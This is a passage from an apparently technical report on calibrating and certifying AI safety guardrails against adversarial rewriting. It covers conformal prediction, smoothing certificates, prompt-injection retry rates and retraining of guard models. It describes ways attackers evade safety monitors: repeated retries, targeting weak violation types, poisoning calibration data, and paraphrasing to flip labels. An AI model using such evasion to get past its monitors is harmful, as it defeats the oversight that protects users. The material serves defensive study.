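The uniform margin can be very pessimistic, because an attack may do the most damage at a threshold nobody would choose. Suppose an attacker can lower the synthetic classifier's score for every violation by 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation. The damage is greatest at θ = 2.45, where the guardrail misses 48% of violations before the attack and 52% after it, so the uniform margin is 0.04. At the threshold for a 10% miss target, the same attack raises the miss rate by only 0.019.

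Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a method that avoids this waste. The operator calibrates on the worst loss that any allowed perturbation could cause, rather than on each example's ordinary loss. For a guardrail, this means replacing each calibration violation's score with its lowest reachable score, then applying the usual order-statistic rule with the original target, without subtracting anything from it. A new violation's lowest reachable score is exchangeable with those in the sample, so the guarantee covers the attack directly.

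The table compares the false-block rates of the two methods for a 10% target and one decision.

| Drop in every violation's score | Uniform margin | Subtracting the margin | Using lowest reachable scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11% | 11% |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 17% | 13% |
| 0.226 | 0.09 | 43% | 16% |
| 1.00 | 0.38 | 100% | 41% |

In the last row, subtraction fails completely, while the method that uses the lowest reachable scores still lets most compliant inputs through. The difference is just as large over 20 decisions. Under subtraction, an attacker who can lower scores by 0.013 uses up the whole budget of 0.005. With the lowest reachable scores, a drop of 0.1 raises the false-block rate only from 53% to 57%. This method needs no more calibration violations than ordinary calibration.

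The comparison depends on the hypothetical attack moving every score by the same amount. A real rewrite may leave most scores unchanged and lower a few to the bottom of the range, in which case the two methods would have about the same downside. The operator also has to know the lowest score that each calibration violation can reach, or a value that is certainly below it. Trying only a handful of rewrites may overestimate that lowest score.

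For classifiers that add random noise to their inputs, Zargarbashi and colleagues lower the target by an amount that depends on the target itself. With the noise and perturbation sizes from their main image experiment, their formula turns a 5% target into a calibration target of about 2.7%. Unlike subtracting a fixed amount, the formula always gives a target above zero, though a very small target still requires a very large sample.

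An operator can also set the threshold first and then find the worst-case miss rate at that one threshold, which again avoids the uniform margin. This requires a second sample of violations, because the threshold fits the violations used to choose it unusually closely, and reusing them makes the guardrail look more robust than it is. Massena and colleagues found a mistake of this type in the proofs of two earlier guarantees and corrected it by drawing independent evaluation data.

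### The cost of zero misses

Some operators want a guardrail that never misses a violation, even under attack. Ray shows that such a guardrail can allow a score only if attacked violations never receive it, so the share of compliant inputs it allows is at most the share whose scores an attacker can't give to a violation. If every range of scores that contains compliant inputs also contains some attacked violations, the guardrail has to block everything.

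With θ at 0.5, the invented classifier B catches every violation, since none score 0.1, and blocks 30% of compliant emails. If an attacker can lower even one violation in a hundred from 0.5 to 0.1, a guardrail with zero misses also has to block emails that score 0.1, which raises the false-block rate from 30% to 100%. An operator who tolerates a 1% miss rate can keep the threshold at 0.5 and the false-block rate at 30%.

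Even without an attack, some classifiers must flag 100% of compliant inputs to avoid missing any violations. The synthetic classifier's scores follow normal distributions, which have no lower limit, so a few violations score as low as any compliant input. The zero-miss result is therefore more a reason to state a nonzero tolerance for misses than a measure of an attack's strength.

η can be large even when the robustness margin is small. If a rewrite lowers the scores of all of B's violations to 0.4, η at θ = 0.5 is as large as it can be, yet lowering θ to 0.4 restores a zero miss rate without blocking any more compliant emails. The guardrail has to block many more compliant emails when the rewritten violations score in the same range as they do. In Ray's rewriting experiments, the attacked violations moved so far into that range that a guardrail with zero misses would have had to block nearly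 everything.

### When the attacker picks the violation

Ray's attacker changes how a violation looks but not which violation it is. The miss rates in the proof are averaged over a fixed mix of violations, the same mix as in the calibration sample. Real attackers choose which violations to attempt, so their mix may differ from the sample's.

The guardrail described earlier misses 5% of leaks overall but 32% of those involving bank details, which make up a tenth of the total. An attacker who only wants bank details gets through 32% of the time without rewriting anything. Even if the robustness margin were zero, the operator's 5% guarantee would be of no use against this attacker. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that their own guarantee likewise doesn't hold for any particular input, class or subpopulation.

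If the operator knows how the mix of violations will change, reweighting can account for it. Angelopoulos and colleagues multiply each loss by the ratio of the example's new frequency to its old one. If bank leaks go from a tenth of violations to all of them, a missed bank leak counts ten times and a missed address leak does not count. The allowance for the next, unseen violation also rises from 1 to 10, so a 5% target takes 199 calibration violations instead of 19. About 20 of the 199 would be bank leaks, roughly the number needed to calibrate on bank leaks alone.

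However, the guardrail's operator won't know the attacker's new mix in advance. One response is to set a stricter target for the overall miss rate. If every kind of violation makes up at least a tenth of the calibration mix, concentrating on one kind can multiply the miss rate by at most ten, so a target of 0.5% keeps the average miss rate for each kind at or below 5%. For the synthetic classifier, that means blocking 53% of compliant inputs instead of 20%. Another response, which usually blocks fewer compliant inputs, is to compute a threshold for each kind of violation and use the lowest. This also follows from a result of Angelopoulos and colleagues, and the guardrail doesn't have to identify the kind of violation at run time.

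Both responses protect only the kinds of violation that the operator has listed, and each guarantee holds only on average over calibration samples. An attacker who probes the finished guardrail can find a kind for which the sample was misleading. In the extreme case, the attacker looks for a single violation that gets through and repeats it. With a 5% miss rate, someone who tries violations at random needs 20 attempts on average to find one. If the classifier always gives the same record the same score, that violation will work every time.

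The bound also assumes that the attacker can't influence calibration. Suppose the operator has 99 genuine violations and a 5% target, and an attacker adds 100 very obvious ones to the sample. The rule now uses the tenth smallest of 199 scores instead of the fifth smallest of 99. If all the planted violations score higher than that, the expected miss rate on genuine violations doubles to 10%. A company that collects calibration data from attacks reported by its users would be vulnerable to this attack.

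### When the attacker can try again

Trying different wordings for the same violation does not increase η, because η is defined using the attacker's best rewrite within the budget. But retries matter a great deal if the operator estimated the margin from one fixed insertion, because an attacker without access to the classifier can use them to search for the rewrite that an attacker with full knowledge would choose immediately.

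Retries also add decisions. An operator might set H = 20 because ordinary episodes have 20 steps. If blocked attempts stretch an attacked episode to 80 proposals, each with a miss probability of 0.5%, the bound rises from 10% to 40% even with a margin of zero. H must therefore count every proposal the attacker can cause, and a guardrail that lets the agent continue indefinitely after a block has no finite H. Claude Code's limit on refusals caps blocked attempts.

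How much an attacker gains from retrying depends on how the misses are distributed across violations. Suppose the average miss rate is 5%. If every attempt at every violation has an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed 64% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost always will. If instead 5% of violations always get through and the rest never do, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a violation that was caught and has to try a different one.

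Real systems seem to be somewhere in between. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines repeated attempts at math problems and at jailbreaks. For each item, the chance that every attempt fails drops exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over items, it drops only as a power law, because some items have a tiny chance of success per attempt. An average over many violations therefore understates the danger from an attacker who can choose which violation to attempt, since the chance of repeated failure drops exponentially fast for the easiest ones.

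Attacks on a whole agent show a similar pattern. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would reach 98% within 20 attempts, so either some cases were much harder than others or the attempts were not independent. With safeguards, the success rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. These rates cover the model and its safeguards together, so they don't measure η for any classifier, but they show that a single-attempt rate can be a poor predictor of how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

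A block can also change how much risk the next proposal's score indicates. Ray illustrates this with a small invented model in which the agent gets one retry. The first proposal scores high 40% of the time and low otherwise. It is a violation 80% of the time when it scores high and 20% when it scores low. If the guardrail allows it, the episode ends; otherwise the agent makes a second proposal, which always scores 0.2. That second proposal is a violation 60% of the time after a blocked high score, but only 2% after a blocked low one.

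A guardrail that blocks only high scores stops the first risky proposal and then allows its replacement. The episode is unsafe 36% of the time, with 12 percentage points coming from low-scoring violations that are allowed immediately and 24 from retries. To reduce this risk to 5%, a guardrail with one fixed threshold must block an average of 1.14 compliant proposals per episode. A guardrail that can also use the step number blocks 0.86. One that stores the first score blocks only 0.55, because it can block the retry if the first score was high and allow it if the first score was low.

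Memory helps here because the current score alone can't distinguish the two retries. The same example also shows a weakness in the episode bound. Violations the agent proposes after a block may not resemble the calibration sample, especially if the agent has read the attacker's inserted text and changed its plan.

Even with the mix of violations and the number of attempts under control, the operator still needs a limit on η̄, or on the lowest score each violation can reach, that holds for every allowed rewrite. Ray lists verifying such a limit for meaning-preserving rewrites as an open problem.

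## Proving an upper limit on what a rewrite can do

To calibrate for attacks, an operator needs an upper limit on the robustness margin, but a successful attack, such as Ray's 16-token insertion, gives only a lower limit. A failed attack gives a lower limit of zero, since an attacker can always leave the text unchanged.

Using a lower limit in place of an upper one is dangerous. Suppose an operator has a 10% target miss rate for a single decision and finds attacks that raise the miss rate by 4 percentage points, so they calibrate to 6%. If an untested rewrite can raise the miss rate by 15 points, the miss rate can reach 21%. Ray therefore allows margin-aware calibration only with a verified upper bound. There are too many possible insertions to test them all, so the operator needs a proof that covers every rewrite in the budget.

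A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a particular input can alter the classifier's decision. An attacker can't get a certified violation past the guardrail, so the share of violations that the guardrail catches but can't certify is an upper limit on η. The limit may be loose, because a method can fail to certify an input even when no allowed change would alter the decision.

### Averaging over random changes

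Randomized smoothing makes a classifier easier to certify. The operator makes many randomly altered copies of an input and classifies each one. The smoothed score is the share of copies flagged. Two similar inputs produce mostly the same altered copies, so their smoothed scores can't be far apart, even if the underlying classifier is erratic. The argument doesn't use the model's internals, so it also works for a model the operator can only query.

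The formula is simplest for images. Suppose the operator adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and the classifier flags a share p of the noisy copies. If an attacker then changes the image by a total distance of r, the classifier still flags at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

of the copies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, a change of size 0.25 leaves at least 78% flagged, and a change of size 0.5 leaves at least 61%. The attacker can't get the share below half with a change smaller than 0.64. The formula assumes the worst classifier that would flag the same share of the original's copies, which is why it holds for all of them.

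More noise gives a stronger guarantee but makes the copies harder to recognize. The operator also has to estimate p from a sample of copies and use the low end of a confidence interval, which takes a lot of computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues ran their image classifier 2,000 times per image, 50 times to choose the label and 1,950 times to certify it. They certified 70% of ImageNet photographs against changes of size 0.14 and 55% against changes of 0.5. Calling a judge 2,000 times before every email would be impractical for most operators.

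### Building the bound into the threshold

Researchers usually use conformal prediction to produce a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. For a guardrail, the set includes "violation" when the score is at or above θ. Robust conformal prediction keeps the guarantee under attack by allowing for the largest possible change in the score. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) describes two ways to make this allowance.

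When the bound is applied at calibration time, the operator replaces the score of each violation in the calibration set with the lowest score a rewrite can reach, or with a provable lower bound on that score, as in the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues. The order-statistic rule then gives a lower θ.

With a test-time bound, the operator keeps the θ set by ordinary calibration. For each incoming record, the guardrail computes the highest score the record could have had before an attack and blocks the record if that score is at least θ. This works because an unattacked violation scores at least θ with the required probability, and the computed score is never lower than the record's original score.

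The calibration-time version does the extra work once, on known violations. The test-time version repeats it for every record, but lets the operator change the assumed attack budget without recalibrating. The two versions also cover opposite edits. If an attacker can insert up to 16 tokens, a calibration-time bound has to cover every such insertion into a known violation, while a test-time bound has to cover every way of deleting up to 16 tokens from the record received.

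### A limit on the score instead of the miss rate

When the same limit of 0.5 applies to every score, lowering the threshold θ by 0.5 produces the same decisions as adding 0.5 to every score. In Ray's synthetic classifier, which has normally distributed scores, this gives a θ of 1.22 and a false-block rate of about 11% for one decision with a 10% target.

Suppose the operator can prove that no rewrite lowers any score by more than 0.5. The operator then lowers the threshold from 1.22 to 0.72, which raises the false-block rate to 24%. The uniform margin for the same attack is 2Φ(0.25) − 1, or about 0.197. That is more than the 10% target, so an operator who subtracted it from the target would have to block everything.

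The bound on the score does better because lowering the threshold also reduces how much an attack can raise the miss rate. At θ = 1.22, the attack raises the miss rate from 10% to 22%. At θ = 0.72, fewer violations score just above the threshold, so the attack raises the miss rate only from 3.7% to 10%.

A loose proof has a serious drawback, though. In the table below, the attacker can actually lower every score by 0.5, but the operator's proof may allow for a larger drop. The first row makes no allowance for attacks.

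| Largest drop allowed for | θ | False-block rate | Miss rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22 | 11% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 24% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 41% | 3.7% |
| 1.5 | −0.28 | 61% | 1.1% |
| 2.0 | −0.78 | 78% | 0.3% |

If the lowest upper limit an operator can prove is four times the true one, the guardrail blocks 78% of compliant inputs when blocking 24% would have been enough. Longer episodes also raise the false-block rate. With 20 decisions and the same 10% target for the episode, the rate is 53% with no allowance and 72% with an allowance of 0.5.

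### From 10,000 samples to one

Earlier robust conformal methods averaged the score over noisy copies of each input and needed roughly 10,000 copies to estimate the average precisely enough. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski replaced the average with a count of the copies scoring above a cut-off. Counts allow narrower confidence intervals, and 150 copies were enough on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images.

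Their method also needs only one bound, whereas earlier methods computed one for every calibration or test input. One is enough because the Gaussian formula depends on the input only through the share p. Suppose ordinary calibration gives a rule that blocks an input when at least 90% of its noisy copies score above the cut-off. With σ = 0.5 and attacks of size 0.25, the operator calculates once that an attack can lower 90% to 78%, then lowers the blocking threshold to 78% for every input.

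Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, reduced the number of copies to one. They add noise once to each calibration input and each new input, then calibrate as usual but with a stricter target. Their proof bounds the error rate of the whole procedure, so they do not need to estimate a smoothed score for any single input. The resulting label sets were about as small as those from the counting method with 70 to 110 copies.

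Replacing p with the miss target τ in the Gaussian formula gives the stricter target. With σ = 0.5 and attacks of size 0.5, a 5% target becomes 0.4%, and the smallest usable calibration sample grows from 19 violations to 244. Using less computation at run time can therefore require collecting many more violations beforehand.

This guarantee holds on average over the noise. If the noise is fixed, an attacker can break it, so the guardrail has to draw new noise for each input. A resubmitted violation then gets a new score each time, and an attacker who can retry often enough may get through by luck.

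In their later work, Zargarbashi and colleagues used a similar shortcut for certificates. They run the full certificate only on a calibration set, then use the results to tune a faster rule that uses one noisy copy of the input. The rule may approve an input whose label an attacker has changed, but on average it does so for at most 5% of inputs. On ImageNet, with changes of size 0.14, the rule certified 56% of images, compared with 70% for the full certificate, and false approvals made up 2.3% of all images under the paper's risk measure. Certifying an image took one run of the model instead of 1,950, although choosing the label still took 50. The gap was wider for changes of size 0.5, where the rule certified 29% of images and the full certificate 55%.

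### Deleting words at random

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, so methods for text delete words at random instead. Suppose the operator makes copies of a text by deleting each word independently with probability q, and the classifier flags a share p of the copies. If an attacker then inserts r words into the text, random deletion removes all of them with probability qʳ, leaving text distributed exactly like a shortened copy of the original. The classifier therefore still flags at least p × qʳ of the copies of the altered text.

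A similar argument applies when an attacker substitutes r words. Deletion removes all the substituted words with probability qʳ, in which case the attack has no effect. The flagged share therefore falls by at most 1 − qʳ. The table shows both limits when 95% of a text's copies are flagged and the deletion rate is 90%.

| Words changed | Share still flagged after insertions | Share still flagged after substitutions |
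|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 85.5% | at least 85.0% |
| 3 | at least 69.3% | at least 67.9% |
| 6 | at least 50.5% | at least 48.1% |
| 12 | at least 26.8% | at least 23.2% |
| 16 | at least 17.6% | at least 13.5% |

A classifier that decides by majority vote is safe here against six insertions. A guardrail could instead block whenever at least 17% of the copies are flagged as harmful, which would still catch this text after 16 insertions. But it would also block any compliant text with at least 17% of its copies flagged.

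*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) improves on a fixed deletion rate by deleting a larger share of the words in longer texts. Its basic method keeps roughly the same number of words from every text above a certain length. A second version, AdaptDel+, tunes that number separately for different ranges of length. The paper tests both with RoBERTa, a small language model, after fine-tuning it on shortened texts. The certified radius in the table is the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that provably can't change a correct label. It is averaged over all texts, and misclassified texts count as zero.

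| Task | Accuracy without smoothing | AdaptDel: accuracy | AdaptDel: mean radius | AdaptDel+: accuracy | AdaptDel+: mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp star ratings | 69.3% | 57.0% | 0.99 | 56.2% | 0.77 |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.86 | 88.1% | 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6.25 | 96.9% | 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 97.9% | 5.65 | 95.1% | 10.69 |

The method works best when the evidence is spread throughout the text. The spam emails average 228 words, and accuracy barely falls even though the basic method keeps only about 23 of them. But a guardrail often has to find a single detail. If an email is a violation because it contains one account number, a 90% deletion rate removes that number from nine copies in ten, so the smoothed score would be low even without an attack.

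An operator who knows which fields outsiders can write to could delete words only from those fields. The proposed email would stay whole, and the argument about insertions would still hold, because deletion would remove all the inserted words with probability qʳ. At a deletion rate of 100%, the classifier wouldn't see the untrusted fields at all. Claude Code's guardrail treats tool results this way.

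Certifying a text takes 5,000 copies of it, 1,000 to choose the label and 4,000 to find the radius. Huang and colleagues report that their two methods take between 1.8 and 4.1 seconds per text on a data-center graphics processor. A judge with billions of parameters would take much longer.

Larger certified radii didn't clearly make the classifier harder to attack in practice. The basic method's mean radii were 14% to 32% larger than those from a fixed deletion rate, but the two methods did about equally well against most of the five published attacks that Huang and colleagues tried. A certified radius measures the robustness a method can prove, so part of an increase can come from a better proof.

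Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested deletion-based certificates on AG News, a task of sorting news articles into four topics. The table shows the share of articles certified against a given number of inserted tokens.

| Inserted tokens | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 98.5% | 89.3% | 77.9% | 61.8% | 38.8% | 14.6% |
| One-copy rule | 100.0% | 70.7% | 45.2% | 23.9% | 10.3% | 4.5% |

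If a guardrail's violations behaved like these articles, the full certificate would limit η to about 0.09 for one inserted token and 0.84 for five. An operator who subtracted the one-token margin from a 10% miss target would be left with a target of about 1%.

### Replacing words

Certificates for word substitution address an attacker who swaps words for synonyms. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) hide a random selection of the words in a text, fill the gaps with similar words and classify the result, repeating this 1,000 times per text. They also group the altered copies by meaning and keep only the largest group, assuming that the other copies have changed the original's meaning.

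If an attacker changes d of a text's n words and each copy keeps s words unaltered, the chance that the kept words include a changed one is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The share of copies with a given label can then change by at most γΔ. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, represents how stable the classifier's answer is when similar words fill the gaps.

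The result depends heavily on γ. For a 20-word text in a two-label task, with five words kept and 95% of copies classified correctly, the majority label is safe against two substitutions if γ = 1 and six if γ = 0.5. A certificate based on γ below 1 is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for that value.

With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, the mean certified radius was 1.58 words on short film reviews, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on math word problems. Without the grouping step, the radii were 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05, so most of the robustness did not depend on that step.

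These radii are better treated as estimates than as proven limits. The proof requires two texts to produce the same copy whenever the words that differ between them are hidden. But the method fills each gap with synonyms of the hidden word, so if an attacker has changed that word, the synonyms can change too. The method also groups the copies by meaning, which depends on the text, and the proof of the basic bound doesn't cover that step. The radius also applies only to a shortened version of the input, because a language model first reduces the input to its most important words. Changing one word of the original could affect which words the model keeps.

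### A 16-token insertion and a full paraphrase

CluCERT doesn't cover Ray's 16-token insertion because it defines distance only between texts of the same length. Deletion-based certificates allow insertions, and some have radii large enough to cover this one, which adds at most about 16 words. AdaptDel+ had a mean radius of 12.35 words on the spam emails, and the standard error implies a standard deviation of about 7, so some emails must have radii above 16.

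That is encouraging for long texts with plenty of evidence in them, but most of the results are much weaker. The mean radius was below 11 words on the other three tasks and below one word on Yelp. On AG News, the full certificate covered only 15% of articles against five inserted tokens. The experiments tested classification of topics, sentiment, spam and unreliable news. A guardrail for tool calls might have smaller radii if its decisions depend on a few words.

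None of these certificates can cover a full paraphrase. Someone who rewords a 228-word email might replace 100 words. Certifying a majority vote against 100 substitutions would require a deletion rate above 99.3%, which would leave fewer than two words of the email on average. Huang and colleagues describe edit distance as a syntactic stand-in for attacks that preserve meaning.

The number of texts in a certified region can give a misleading impression of safety. For the median spam email, AdaptDel+ certified a region containing more than 10⁷² texts, but nearly all of them are nonsense that no attacker would send, and a simple paraphrase lies outside the region.

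An edit-distance limit can also include rewrites that fix the violation. A dozen edits are enough to remove the bank details from an email, which may make it compliant, but a guardrail certified against all edits of that size would still have to block it. This problem doesn't arise when the attacker can only add text elsewhere in the record, because the email itself stays the same.

### Checking a region of activations

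The number of possible texts matters less if the proof works with activations. In many safety classifiers, a language model turns the text into a list of activations x, and a final layer computes the score σ(w·x + b), the same form as a linear probe. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) collect the activations of known harmful prompts, draw a region around them and check whether every point in the region scores above the threshold.

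For a box, in which each activation xᵢ lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ, the check takes one calculation. A positive weight makes the score lowest at lᵢ, and a negative weight makes it lowest at uᵢ. The lowest value before applying σ is therefore

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, so is the score at every other point in the box. The check is exact and takes time proportional to the number of activations.

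Suppose a classifier gives two activations weights of 2 and −1, with b = 0 and a threshold of 0.6. If the first activation ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1, the worst point in the box is (1, 1). Its score is σ(1), or 0.73, so the box passes. Adding a harmful prompt at (0.5, 0), which also scores 0.73, extends the box and moves the worst point to (0.5, 1), which scores 0.5. The box now fails, even though the classifier catches every prompt used to draw it. There may be no text that produces the activations at that corner.

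Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They enclosed 10,000 toxic statements from ToxiGen in either a single box or several smaller ones around clusters of similar statements. They rotated the boxes to fit the data more tightly, which doesn't affect the check. Every configuration failed for all three classifiers at both thresholds they tried.

The failures at least partly reflect real weaknesses. Some of the toxic statements used to draw the regions scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold. But any box that contains a missed statement has to fail, so the operator could have found these misses by scoring the statements directly. The failing corners can't be converted back into text, so the check doesn't give the operator new examples to fix.

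They also modeled the harmful activations with Gaussian distributions and calculated how much of each distribution scored above the threshold. The table compares this coverage with the results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test statements. The lower threshold for BERT and GPT-2 is the lowest score of any harmful test statement. Llama's two thresholds are the same.

| Classifier | Threshold | Gaussian coverage | Harmful statements caught | Harmless statements blocked |
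|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86% | 6% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100% | 3% |

Coverage is a poor substitute for the miss rate. At the higher thresholds, GPT-2 has the highest coverage of the three and BERT has the lowest. But on the test statements, Llama is clearly the best, and GPT-2 catches about as many harmful statements as BERT while blocking four times as many harmless ones. This mismatch may arise because the Gaussian fits the activations badly, or because 100 statements are too few to represent the rest. At the lower threshold, BERT reaches full coverage but blocks 59% of harmless statements.

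Even a region that passed wouldn't limit the robustness margin, because Kezins and colleagues draw the regions around unattacked statements, and a rewrite can move the activations outside them. The single box for Llama contained only 23% of new harmful statements, even without any attempt to evade it. To limit the margin, the operator would have to prove that every rewrite within the budget stays in the region, which requires analyzing the whole language model. Existing methods for that either don't scale to large models or give bounds too loose to be useful.

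### Calibrating on attacked examples

An operator who can't prove a limit on how far an attack can move a score can still attack the calibration violations and set θ from the resulting scores. If the operator and the attacker use the same procedure, the attacked calibration violations are exchangeable with attacked violations in deployment, and the ordinary guarantee applies.

*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) examines what happens when the attack used at calibration differs in strength from the attack at test time. A stronger attack at calibration makes the resulting rule more cautious. The paper also shows that the error rate stays close to its target over a range of test-time attack strengths, and that calibrating with a stronger attack shifts this range upward without widening it.

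Suppose the operator of the synthetic classifier calibrates to a 10% miss rate using an attack that lowers every score by 0.5. The miss rate in deployment is then between 7% and 13% if the real attack lowers scores by between 0.31 and 0.66. A weaker attack causes fewer misses, so only the upper end of that range matters for safety. An attack that lowers scores by 1.0 produces a miss rate of 22%, the same as an attack of 0.5 against a guardrail with no allowance for attacks.

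The proof covers small changes to inputs made of continuous numbers, and assumes that the model responds smoothly to them. Qian and Xing's experiments use an attack that takes a single step in the direction that most increases the model's error. Rewording has no equivalent of step size for controlling an attack's strength. Two 16-token insertions can differ in whether they cause a judge to err, so calibrating on attacks of the right length doesn't ensure that those attacks are strong enough.

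Calibrating on a badly chosen attack could make a guardrail less safe. The two Claude models in Ray's test missed fewer violations after the insertion. If the insertion raised their scores generally, an operator who calibrated only on the attacked versions would set θ too high for ordinary violations. Calibrating on the lowest score among the original and all its attacked versions avoids this. The guarantee then covers an attacker who picks the most effective rewrite from the operator's list, but a rewrite outside the list can still push the miss rate above the target.

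If the score is computed from a representation that an attack can't change, there is no need to bound the change in score. The margin against that attack is exactly zero, and the operator can keep the ordinary threshold. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks in network traffic, takes this approach. It notes that earlier robust conformal methods all keep the same representation and limit how far its score can move. The new approach may cause the classifier to block more compliant inputs, though, if the features it has to ignore would have helped it recognize them.

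## Making the classifier harder to move

Proving a limit on the robustness margin does not reduce it, but an operator can reduce it by retraining the classifier so that its score depends less on wording, giving the classifier input that is harder to disguise, or using exact checks instead of the score for decisions those checks can settle.

### Training paraphrases to score alike

Pinneri and Louizos retrained the six guard models whose labels they had seen flip under paraphrase. For each of a chatbot's answers, they collected paraphrases, scored every wording, chose a common target p̂ and adjusted the model to reduce the average distance from it:

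L = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|,

where p₁ to pₙ are the scores of the n wordings. The method needs no human labels, because the targets come from the model's own scores. It trains a small number of added weights and runs on a single graphics processor.

A poor choice of p̂ can make the guardrail miss answers it used to catch. Suppose five wordings of a harmful answer have risk scores of 0.10, 0.30, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and θ is 0.6, so the guardrail catches three of them. The mean score is 0.59, so a model that learned to give all five wordings the mean would be consistent but would miss every one.

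In practice, training toward the mean pushed scores toward "safe" until some models no longer rated any answer confidently unsafe. The models then rarely changed their labels, but their accuracy fell slightly on BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot answers that people have labeled for safety.

Pinneri and Louizos therefore let the target depend on which side the outliers are on. They convert the scores to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and compute Bowley's skewness from the three quartiles:

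(Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁).

Their rule uses safety scores, but it can be restated for risk scores. If the skewness is clearly negative, a few wordings score much lower than the rest, and the target is around the 75th percentile. If it is clearly positive, a few wordings score much higher, and the target is around the 25th percentile. For roughly symmetric scores, the target is near the 60th percentile, which leans toward caution. In the example, the skewness is −0.73 and the target is 0.85, so training raises the scores of the two evasive wordings instead of lowering the other three.

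The rule follows the majority of scores even when the majority is wrong. If the five scores were 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.90, the target would be 0.15, and the model would learn to allow the two wordings it had caught. The method has no labels, so it can't distinguish a correct catch from a false alarm.

The table shows the results with the skew-aware target. The flip rate is the average over the same three groups as before: confidently unsafe, in between and confidently safe. Accuracy and calibration error are for BeaverTails.

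| Guard model | Flip rate | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 0.256 → 0.183 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 0.283 → 0.185 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 0.087 → 0.127 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 0.047 → 0.089 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.444 |
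| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 0.483 → 0.423 |

Flip rates fell for all six models. Pinneri and Louizos report that calibration error fell by up to 40%, but the largest drop in their results is about 35%, and calibration error rose for both Granite models. ShieldGemma 2B had the largest relative drop in flip rate, yet it still labeled fewer than half of the BeaverTails answers correctly.

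Training can also remove correct distinctions. It raised Llama Guard 3 8B's risk score for the paraphrase about unauthorized access from 0.10 to 0.56, so the model now labels the paraphrase unsafe, as it does the original instruction to let nobody in. If the paraphrase is milder than the original, this is a new false alarm.

These results provide little evidence about robustness to an attacker who searches for a wording that works, and Pinneri and Louizos state that their method addresses natural variation, not adversarial attacks. Even without such a search, when they rewrote answers in styles absent from the training data, such as legal language and pirate talk, retrained models still labeled at least one version safe for between 17% and 37% of the confidently unsafe answers. The rate was lower than before retraining for every model, but an attacker needs only one version that passes. All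 of these tests also kept θ at 0.5, so part of the improvement could come from an overall shift in scores.

### Training on rewritten violations

An operator with labeled violations can train the classifier on rewritten versions of them, but harmless inputs may then score higher too. Zenity Labs' *Moving The Decision Boundary of LLM Safety Classifiers*, a security company's blog post, describes training Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on attacks it had missed. Detection rose from about 30% to 99.2% on attacks from the same collection. But harmless inputs also began to score extremely high, so θ had to be very high to keep false blocks down, and at a 0.1% false-block rate ProtectAI's detector did better.

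The post gives few details, but a more careful experiment found a similar trade-off. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested 647 harmful requests, each written in indirect, direct and blunt versions. Two annotators checked 100 of these sets. One judged that the request stayed the same across versions in 97 sets, and the other in all 100. Gemma 4 31B, a Google chatbot model, answered 340 of the indirect requests and 12 of the blunt ones. The guard models were also weaker against indirect wording. With θ set to block 1% of ordinary prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones.

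Karne then trained another guard model, Qwen3Guard, on 450 of the requests. After every training run, Karne reset θ so that the model blocked 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. In the table, the "violations caught" column covers 105 new requests that the chatbot answers when the wording is indirect. The last column covers harmless prompts that contain a violent word, such as "how do I kill a computer process?"

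| Training data | Violations caught | Indirect harmless prompts blocked | Harmless prompts with violent words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
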